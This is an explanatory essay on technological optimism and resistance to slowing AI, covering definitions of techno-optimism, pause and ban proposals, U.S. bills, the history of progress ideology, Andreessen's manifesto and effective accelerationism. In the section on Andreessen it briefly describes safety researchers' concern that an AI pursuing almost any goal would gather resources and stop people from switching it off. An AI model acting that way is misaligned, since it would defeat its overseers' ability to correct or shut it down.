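# Technological optimism and resistance to slowing AI: the ideology, the arguments and the influence of tech leaders

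## What is technological optimism, and what would slowing AI mean?

Technological optimism, often shortened to techno-optimism, is the belief that technology makes the good in human life outweigh the bad, or will do so with effort. The term dates from the years after the Second World War. It drew new attention in 2023, when the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in its name. It now comes up regularly in arguments over whether to slow artificial intelligence (AI). Slowing AI means any deliberate reduction in the rate of improvement of the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Opponents often call it deceleration.

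The terms "technological optimism" and "slowing AI" each cover positions that have little in common. Whether people oppose slowing AI because they are techno-optimists therefore depends on the kind of optimism and the kind of slowdown.

### What techno-optimists believe

The definition above follows the philosopher John Danaher, whose 2022 paper *Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence* was one of the first systematic treatments of the subject. Danaher defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that the good prevails over the bad, or will, and that technology plays a key part in making this happen.

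Peter Königs, another philosopher, objected in the same year that this was too demanding. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if they have no opinion on whether the world is good on balance. Königs also doubted that the overall balance of good and bad matters in practice, because people want to know whether to welcome a new technology or hold it back. He defines an optimist as someone who considers a technology's possible outcomes and their likelihoods and judges that, taken together, they make its arrival preferable to the status quo.

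The difference shows when one of the possible outcomes is a disaster. Königs imagines a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of ending the human species. He counts someone who believes this about AI as a pessimist, even though that person thinks AI will probably improve life. If we simply weight each outcome by its probability, the technology is worth having only if extinction would be less than four times as bad as the benefits would be good, which few people would accept. Königs does not commit to this rule or say how small the risk of extinction would have to be for superintelligent AI to be welcome.

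Optimists also differ in how much they claim. Andreessen claims in his manifesto that more technology can solve every material problem, including those technology created, according to two scholars of technology and society writing in The Conversation. Others make the weaker claim that technology has been good overall, though some inventions do harm.

Much technological optimism is a view about the record so far, that people are better off than ever before and that innovation is largely the reason. According to the textbook chapter *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, critics do not deny that modern technology has brought improvements. But optimism about AI is mostly a forecast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone can accept the whole historical record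 and still doubt such a forecast, because the record contains no machine that could do most human thinking.

For policy, the most important difference is whether good results come by themselves. If they do, the sensible course is not to interfere. Danaher defends only a modest optimism, in which, as Jonny Thomson explains in Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, a good outcome depends on people building the right institutions. Amodei reasons similarly about AI. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, a figure that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If these odds were fixed, his view would be close to Königs's example of pessimism. But Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they depend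 on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Someone who thinks this way can be optimistic about AI if people build it carefully and pessimistic if they race to build it.

### Ideology and imaginary

People in this debate often make arguments like "AI will cure most major diseases, so nobody should slow it down." The first half is techno-optimism about one technology. The second half follows only with further premises, for instance that slower development would delay the cures by a long time and that the extra time would do little to improve safety.

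Some critics would call the whole sentence ideology, a word with two different uses. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs and values that guides a group's actions. The sentence is part of an ideology if, say, a group of founders and investors believe it along with related ideas about markets, government and progress, and act on those beliefs. People who want to slow AI may well have an ideology in this sense too, and the label is not a criticism of either side.

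In the critical sense the word is an accusation: the beliefs also hide or serve particular interests. Raymond Geuss, a philosopher at Cambridge, separated several forms of the accusation in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). An epistemic critic holds that the belief is false or that its holders lack good grounds for it. A functional critic holds that the belief helps to keep an unjust power in place, whether or not it is true. A genetic critic looks to origins, and holds that people came to the belief from discreditable motives of which they are unaware. (Geuss also described a positive sense, in which an ideology is an outlook that a group would do well to acquire.)

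In the example, the epistemic critic doubts that AI will cure the diseases. The functional critic points out that the sentence helps AI companies avoid regulation, and the genetic critic suspects that the speaker believes it because he owns shares in those companies. The survey *Theories of Ideology* notes that people who use "ideology" as a criticism tend to assume that a reasonably just society could do without ideologies, while those who use the word neutrally leave open the possibility that complex societies need them.

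The two scholars in The Conversation mainly criticize techno-optimism for whose interests it serves. In their view, it puts the interests of people who already hold wealth and power above everyone else's, and the belief in a technological fix for every problem is "rather convenient" for those who stand to profit. They may be right, but the belief would be just as convenient if it were true. Their argument that social media companies promised connection but left the deeper causes of loneliness untouched does bear on whether the belief is true.

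Explaining why someone holds a belief does not refute it. An investor's shares may explain why she expects great things of AI, and a safety researcher's salary may explain why he expects disaster, but whether AI cures diseases or escapes control does not depend on who gains from predicting it. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that concludes from the origins of a belief that its holders are unjustified. Such an argument needs more than a motive to succeed, and the same standard applies to both sides.

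Johanna Ahola-Launonen, who studies hopes and fears about technology, gives a further reason for treating the sides alike. She argues in Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* that optimists and pessimists both combine evidence with values, emotions and assumptions. Some of the strongest optimistic visions draw as much on Romantic ideas of redemption as on Enlightenment ideas of science. Yet audiences often assume that optimism is the rational position before anyone has shown that it is, and dismiss the alternatives as emotional. This claim about how audiences receive arguments doesn't settle which arguments are sound.

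The last of the three concepts, the sociotechnical imaginary, is a publicly shared picture of a desirable future that people expect to reach through science and technology. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne write in *Shaping the future* that in 2009 it concerned how national science projects express an idea of the nation, and that in 2015 Jasanoff widened it to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A private hope is therefore not enough. The example sentence expresses an imaginary when ministers repeat it, agencies write it into funding programmes, and both treat the disease-free future as a reason to approve the next data centre.

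According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Jasanoff's Harvard STS Program, imaginaries are less explicit and less tied to a single issue than policy agendas, and politicians are less accountable for them. They help to justify new investment, and the resulting advances strengthen the state's claim to be a good steward of the public interest. Refusing a technology can play the same part. Research that the program presents describes how Austria came to imagine itself as a country free of nuclear power and genetically modified food. A future in which humanity refrained from building superintelligence could become an imaginary in the same way.

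### What slowing AI covers

People who argue about slowing AI often have different measures in mind. The simplest is a pause, a temporary halt to training AI systems above some level of capability. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

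The letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. Its signatories wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

Pacing means continuing to develop AI, but only as fast as safety work and outside checks can keep up. The term comes from the proposals of autumn 2026, mainly from Amodei's September essay, in which he asked companies to take adequate time over safeguards and let outside evaluators confirm the work while training continued. He does not regard pacing as a soft version of a pause, which he wrote in November he still considers "infeasible and undesirable".

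Requiring a safety test before release can delay a model's sale without limiting how fast the company trains its next one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such a test in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test every system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and would face steep daily fines for refusing. They could not offer a model to consumers until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This requirement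 would slow AI mainly by making rapid development less profitable, and the size of the effect would depend on how long the tests take and how many models fail.

Other bills would apply earlier in development. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in summer 2026, would create a system of outside audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

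The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement calling for the ban came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

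Even the signatories describe the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Hardin reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both documents, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the statement sets conditions but no dates. It amounts to a safety standard if researchers soon learn to control such systems, and to a permanent ban if they never do. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when training could resume.

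Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, described how a prohibition might be enforced. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ceiling is a hundred times lower than the level at which Hawley and Blumenthal would begin testing, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, would exceed it. Inspectors would also track the world's AI chips, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, but they judge the alternative worse.

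A single law can combine several of these measures. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports. The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the one behind the 2025 statement, because it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

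It is not always clear whether a proposal counts as slowing AI. A moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders has proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would slow AI by limiting its supply of computing power. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, but would not limit the speed of development. In mid-November 2026 it was still unclear which of the proposals before Congress could pass under a divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

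An objection to one of these measures may not apply to the others. Someone who opposes a national pause because foreign rivals would catch up could accept release tests, and someone who thinks release tests are too slow and bureaucratic might still support a treaty against superintelligence.

### Optimists who would slow down, and pessimists who would not

An optimist may favour slowing AI, and a pessimist may oppose it. The 2023 letter states that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". For this kind of optimist, the greater AI's potential benefits, the stronger the reason not to lose them through carelessness.

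Someone who expects advanced AI to end badly still has reason to oppose a slowdown by careful developers alone if they expect reckless ones to take the lead. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has come close to this position. He signed the 2023 letter and has since spoken of "a lot of AI nightmares" and of wishing to slow AI down if he could, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He still builds AI, which Scher and colleagues attribute to a belief that the race would go on without him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

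An optimist's view of slowing AI can also depend on what a slowdown would achieve. Amodei says he has stayed in the field for twelve years because he hopes AI will raise the quality of human life. Over that time, his view of slowing down reversed. He writes that it "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

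## Where did the belief in technological progress come from?

Many people now use "progress" and "technological progress" to mean the same thing. In *Technology* (2010), the cultural historian Leo Marx writes that in the eighteenth century even keen admirers of inventions kept the two apart. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson measured progress by how far people had freed themselves from kings, aristocrats and churches, and they valued inventions chiefly as a means to a just republic. Franklin refused a patent on his stove because he thought that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to let others benefit from theirs.

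By the 1840s this was changing. Marx's main example is a speech that Senator Daniel Webster gave in 1847 to open a new stretch of railway in New Hampshire. Webster praised the railway and the telegraph as nearly miraculous without asking what political purpose they served. His most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. Marx thinks that their growing wealth, and a feeling that the republican revolutions had already succeeded, made the question seem unnecessary. *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (The Frailest Thing, 2011) quotes an earlier essay in which Marx described the result as a "technocratic commitment" to improving technology for its own sake. But Henry Thoreau, who was living at Walden Pond in 1847, dismissed modern inventions as "improved means to an unimproved end".

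The word "technology" took on its modern meaning later still. Until about 1900 it usually meant the study of the practical arts, and hardly anyone used it for the machines themselves. Marx considers the modern meaning hazardous because it lets people talk about technology as a single force that changes society on its own. A railway, for instance, consists of a company, its investors, its workers and the rules they follow, as well as its machines. Someone who says that AI is coming whether we like it or not is treating technology as such a force.

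Marx relies mostly on speeches and books by prominent men, which are weak evidence of what everyone else believed. For *American Technological Sublime* (1994), the historian David Nye used newspapers, letters and diaries to study how crowds reacted to new railways, bridges, skyscrapers and world's fairs. He uses "technological sublime" to mean the awe, often with a touch of terror, that people feel before an enormous or powerful machine. As Sousa explains in *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building*, spectators first feel insignificant, then proud of the human reason that built it. The awe fades as the machine becomes familiar, so the next one has to be bigger or faster to impress people.

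Awe also makes a technology's harms harder to see. At the New York World's Fair of 1939, General Motors and Ford showed visitors the highways of the future but left out the noise, pollution and accidents. Nye concluded that Americans put up little resistance to new technologies at first. Sousa points out that other historians, and Nye himself in other books, have found plenty of resistance. She suspects that Nye was bound to find less of it in a book about awe.

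Nye also thought the technological sublime helped hold the United States together. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer who reviewed the book in *Sublime interventions* (Times Higher Education, 1995), doubted that the feeling was especially American. English crowds lined the Stockton and Darlington railway when it opened in 1825, and Australians and Brazilians took similar pride in their bridges and dams.

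Howard Segal, another historian, studied 25 American writers who described technological utopias between 1883 and 1933. The best known is Edward Bellamy, whose novel *Looking Backward* (1888) imagines a Boston of the year 2000 in which the nation owns all industry and everyone receives an equal income. These writers expected machines to bring abundance and people to become less selfish. According to a summary on Syracuse University Press' page for his book *Technological Utopianism in American Culture*, Segal concluded that American society had built some of the machinery of these utopias without encouraging their values.

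Segal argued that the 25 writers expressed what many Americans of the time believed. In *Communications*, a published exchange with Segal, the scholar Stuart Levine replied that Segal's book included too little of the writers' own work for a reader to judge. Bellamy's novel did sell hundreds of thousands of copies, though, and it shows that people could have faith in technology without having faith in free markets.

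### Religious roots

David Noble traced the belief back a thousand years, arguing in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that religious hopes had inspired Western invention throughout that time, according to The Frailest Thing's 2011 piece of the same name. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena suggested that the practical arts could help humanity recover some of what Adam lost in the Fall. Noble followed this hope through Francis Bacon, who wanted science to restore human dominion over nature, to the astronauts who read from Genesis on the first manned mission to the moon. He also found it among AI researchers who hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into machines.

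A review in The New York Review of Books accepts that early modern science had a strong religious side, but finds Noble's case weak for the twentieth century. Noble conceded that most researchers on artificial intelligence and artificial life called themselves atheists or agnostics. He often treated metaphors as evidence of belief, such as a Human Genome Project founder's phrase "vision of the grail". His earlier books had explained new technologies by the demands of the US Air Force and large corporations. Christian hopes can also hardly account for Japanese industry or the Soviet space programme.

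Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. People may have wanted new tools anyway and defended them in Christian terms because they lived in a Christian society. If so, Noble's medieval sources show how people justified invention, but not why they pursued it.

### How computers became tools of liberation

In 1964, students protesting at Berkeley wore punched computer cards around their necks because they feared their leaders saw them as bits of data. By the mid-1990s, writers in the same part of California promised that computer networks would free individuals and flatten hierarchies.

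The best-known critique of these promises is *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by two scholars in London, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They described a fusion of the hippies' love of personal freedom with the free-market beliefs of the American right. The two fitted together because both groups believed technology would bring about the society they wanted, whether that was a community without bosses or a market without regulators. Barbrook and Cameron thought the mixture especially suited skilled technology workers. These workers were well paid and had unusual freedom in their work, but they were on short contracts and could not challenge the market they depended on.

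The essay's strongest point is that Californian entrepreneurs told the state to keep out of an industry that the state had largely created. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department, and for its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on federal funding. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the American microchip market, Californian companies joined a state-sponsored cartel to fight them off. France's Minitel network, which the state telephone company launched in 1981 with free terminals, gave millions of people online services long before the web.

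This history refutes the claim that private enterprise built the industry alone. It is a weaker argument against those who oppose slowing AI, because they could accept everything Barbrook and Cameron say about subsidies and still conclude that governments should spend more on AI while regulating it as little as before. Minitel is also a limited model, since the open internet overtook it and it closed in 2012.

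Barbrook and Cameron did no research in Silicon Valley for the essay. Barbrook told Schneider, in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), that he and Cameron were busy setting up a master's course and worked from books, magazines and the internet. They were therefore mainly describing *Wired* magazine and the writers around it. Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s first executive editor, writes in *The California Ideology* that he once thought the ideology imaginary but has become more sympathetic to the idea that it exists.

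In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the Stanford communication scholar Fred Turner credits Stewart Brand with bringing hippies and engineers together. Brand was an entrepreneur and publisher who moved between artists, scientists, communes and companies. In 1968 he started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for young people who were leaving the cities to live in communes. It offered deerskin jackets and plans for geodesic domes alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and books on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Brand and his associates later ran an influential online forum, the WELL, and in 1993 they helped create *Wired*.

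In Turner's account, the people who joined communes had given up on party politics and protest, and looked to technology and changes in consciousness to improve society. This made it easier for them to get along with the Republicans of the 1990s, who also admired entrepreneurs and distrusted government. Turner therefore largely rejects the common view that business took over the counterculture and emptied it of its ideals.

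Turner also thinks Barbrook and Cameron derive the ideology from the interests of a class, and he objects that this leaves out how people came to share it. His example in *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* is a 1984 conference near San Francisco, to which Brand and Kelly invited about 150 programmers, known as hackers, to discuss their common values. They could not agree on whether software should be free, but they left with a shared identity. Reporters, who had often portrayed hackers as loners, described the meeting as a Woodstock for computer people. Turner can name the people who carried the ideas from one world to the other, which Barbrook and Cameron could not. But because he follows a single network, we cannot learn from his work how many engineers took its ideas seriously.

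The next major critic, Evgeny Morozov, focused more on how the faith affected people's thinking than on where it came from. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) he attacked "solutionism", the habit of treating complicated social questions as neat problems that the right software can solve. One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin with a camera in its lid that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook, so that households would compete to recycle more. Morozov did not deny that this might work, but he worried that people who recycle for points may stop thinking about why recycling matters, and that nobody asks whether companies should produce less packaging.

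Some problems do have technical solutions. Smallpox was a social disaster, and a vaccine ended it, though only with the help of a worldwide public campaign. Morozov's argument is therefore most useful for testing individual promises about AI. It is stronger against the claim that AI will cure loneliness than against the claim that it will cure cancer.

### The extropians and Nick Land

Two smaller groups went much further than *Wired*, and later accelerationists drew on both. The extropians gathered around the magazine *Extropy*, which the English-born philosopher Max More co-founded in California in 1988. They wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, and most of them trusted markets more than governments to achieve this. In 2004 More proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to prove that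 the restriction is needed and count the benefits people would lose. Opponents of slowing AI still make similar arguments.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single self-reinforcing process that humans do not control and cannot stop. He welcomed its acceleration, but he was not a techno-optimist in Danaher's sense. His 1994 essay *Meltdown* predicts that nothing human will survive the near future, and he did not see this as a reason to slow down. Effective accelerationism, the online movement that began in 2022, combines a similar belief that the process is unstoppable with the extropians' hopes for what it will bring.

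Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, treat extropianism as one strand of the latest version of the Californian Ideology. They use the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a group of related movements that also includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. These movements did share members and ideas, but that shared history cannot explain why someone supports or opposes AI development, because it also produced some of the strongest opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, took part in the extropians' online discussions as a teenager and in 2000 co-founded an institute to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He then became convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international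 halt.

### The optimists' own history

Optimists themselves say their belief comes from looking at how human lives have changed. About four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with about one in 27 in 2020. The share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019.

Technology deserves much of the credit. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed most of the rest to things that even poor countries could adopt, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. Governments and international agencies delivered many of these. The record supports the belief that technology can transform lives more than the belief that it does so best without state involvement.

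Optimists also remember predictions of disaster that failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. The famines he predicted did not come, partly because plant breeders had developed better wheat and rice. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid. Later analysts found that Simon was somewhat lucky, as he would have lost the bet in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century.

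A more worried kind of optimism appeared from about 2010. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American innovation had slowed since the early 1970s because the country had used up its easiest gains, such as free land and the spread of schooling. The investor Peter Thiel complained in the same year that computers had improved enormously while energy, transport and much of medicine had barely advanced. His firm's slogan was "we wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", which was then the maximum length of a Twitter post.

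The productivity figures broadly support them. Economists use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and capital do not explain, as a rough measure of innovation. The economist Robert Gordon estimates that this growth was about 1.9% a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. It recovered for a decade as the internet spread, then fell back.

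The cause of the slowdown matters more for AI policy than the slowdown itself. Thiel puts much of the blame on regulation and on a culture that became afraid of risk, and nuclear power is a favourite example. People who accept this fear that rules on AI could repeat the mistake. Gordon thinks instead that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and running water, could happen only once. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip design has faced little of the regulation that Thiel blames, so regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

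In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of "progress studies" to find out why some societies and institutions innovate more than others. The writers and researchers who took up the idea mostly see progress as fragile. This sets them apart from Land and from the writers whom Barbrook and Cameron criticized for believing that technology would bring freedom by itself. Some people in progress studies oppose slowing AI because they think progress can stop.

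### Beyond California

Critics who trace the belief to California have trouble explaining why it also flourished under very different politics. Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. Barbrook and Cameron themselves mention Singapore, whose government was building a fibre-optic network while trying to control what people read on it. Barbrook later suggested to Schneider that China has a "Shenzhen ideology", which mixes start-up capitalism with Maoism. This was an informal observation, based on a documentary that showed a quotation from Mao on a company's wall.

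These cases suggest that faith in technology came first and that California added the distrust of government. If so, the Californian Ideology better explains why some Americans object to regulating AI than why people around the world expect so much from it.

Even in California, many tech leaders never fitted Barbrook and Cameron's description. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end the human species, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work. In 2017 David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and executives of technology companies. Most supported redistribution, which consistent libertarians oppose, but they were far more hostile to regulation than other Democrats. On this evidence, Barbrook and Cameron were wrong about the industry's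 economic views in general but right about its hostility to regulation, which matters most for slowing AI.

Tech leaders' visions of the future also come from science fiction. Boucher and McAvan document that Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Hassabis all admire the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, though Banks was a socialist who detested the very rich. His novels describe a society without money in which benevolent machines look after everyone. Boucher and McAvan think the billionaires like the novels partly because the novels make rule by superintelligent machines look attractive. Their appeal may equally show that people with different politics can hope for similar things from AI.

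### From the counterculture to the flag

In the 1990s the politics of the internet industry were about equally liberal and libertarian, according to the journalist Jonathan Weber in *'Change the World' idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* (2026). Weber edited a magazine about the industry in San Francisco at the time. He remembers a belief that companies could do well by doing good, and a slogan, "hands off our internet", that reflected a view of government as mainly a threat to freedom. He thinks this consensus weakened in the 2010s, as the start-ups became giants and the public lost trust in social media, and that the political fights of the pandemic years ended it.

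The technological optimism now in favour is nationalist and pro-military. Weber considers Andreessen's 2023 manifesto its best statement, and says that under President Trump this optimism has turned into support for a government-backed industry. Investors who once avoided weapons now put more money into military technology than into any other field except AI. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, has called for "patriotic" investment so that the United States can build data centres, rockets and nuclear plants fast enough to beat China.

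Weber writes from memory and with open regret, and he probably makes the break look sharper than it was. *Wired* put the Republican leader Newt Gingrich on its cover in the 1990s, and the industry had relied on defence contracts for decades. The biggest change is in how its leaders talk about the state. An internet libertarian of 1995 would have opposed a pause on AI as government interference, whereas a nationalist of 2026 is more likely to oppose it because China might not pause, and may want the government to help build data centres.

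## Who opposes slowing AI today, and how do they differ?

Opponents of slowing AI give several reasons, including rivalry with China. Some expect AI to end disease and scarcity, while others think it will spread about as slowly as electricity did. They also disagree about whether AI could kill everyone and which kinds of slowing they could accept.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), bases his argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on economic growth. He believes that everything good depends on growth, and that societies that stop growing turn to infighting and eventually collapse. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going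 for ever.

Andreessen's case for markets follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances. Prices carry that knowledge, and profits reward people who act on it. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He argues that technology and markets together form the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land, and that it raises living standards without limit. Unlike Land, he insists that the machine serves people.

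Andreessen argues that economic and technological growth needs intelligence and energy, and that AI supplies the intelligence. In his view, slowing AI therefore slows everything else, including medicine. This leads to his most notorious claim, that preventing AI from existing when it could have saved lives is "a form of murder".

Someone could accept much of this and still want AI to slow down. Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It leaves out harms such as pollution, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular technology is worth having. Markets may well work better than central planning, but market economies also require safety tests for drugs and aircraft. If people who delay a cure are guilty of deaths they never intended, so are people who release a dangerous system too early. How many lives would be lost to a delay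 depends on how much AI speeds up medicine, which the manifesto leaves open.

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He believes a "demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". His list of enemies also includes central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture (an industry's shaping of its own rules to suit itself) and the precautionary principle, under which governments should restrict a technology that might do serious harm even before the evidence is conclusive. The inclusion of sustainability is odd, because Andreessen also counts Nordhaus among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and Nordhaus won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change and has long argued for taxing carbon.

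Andreessen thinks that people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment. This is a debunking argument, and he offers no evidence for it.

Andreessen's manifesto says little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is computer code that people write and control, and that evolution has not given it a drive to survive. This is a fair reply to the fear of a machine with human hatreds, but most safety researchers worry instead that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Andreessen thought existing laws were mostly enough to deal with criminal uses of AI.

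His firm, a16z, still promotes these views. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their podcast about the manifesto on 1 January, and a16z also released an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*. Its policy staff want governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the interviewer told listeners he was more worried than his guest, a16z's Matt Perault, that companies may train powerful models in secret and use them internally without the safety standards they apply to public products. Rules about how customers use AI would do little to prevent that.

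### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen's list of patron saints begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two anonymous leaders of effective accelerationism. 404 Media reported at the time that he had also put the movement's abbreviation, e/acc, in his Twitter handle. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon now runs Extropic, an AI hardware company that had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

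Verdon and Bayeslord set out the movement's reasoning in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with an idea that the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation. England proposed that matter that receives a steady supply of energy, as the Earth does from the sun, tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat.

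Verdon and Bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder). Life does this by copying itself, and intelligence helps it find more energy. They regard companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to where they are useful. More intelligent machines would continue this process. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process. They have no special attachment to biological life, and they expect intelligence to leave it behind as it spreads to the stars.

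The physics supports much less than this. One of the results they cite, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, compares a process with the same process run backwards. If σ is the entropy produced, in suitable units, then

P(forward, +σ) / P(backward, −σ) = e^σ

A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to undo itself. But the formula alone cannot show which of two futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily each gets started. A pile of firewood can sit for years, even though burning it would produce far more entropy. So the formula does not imply that the universe favours a world with advanced AI over one without it, or fast development over slow.

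Even with better physics, what tends to happen would not determine what people ought to do. A reader of the notes made this objection with a story about a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but refuses, explaining that it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. No one would think the doctor was right, even though decay is as natural as growth.

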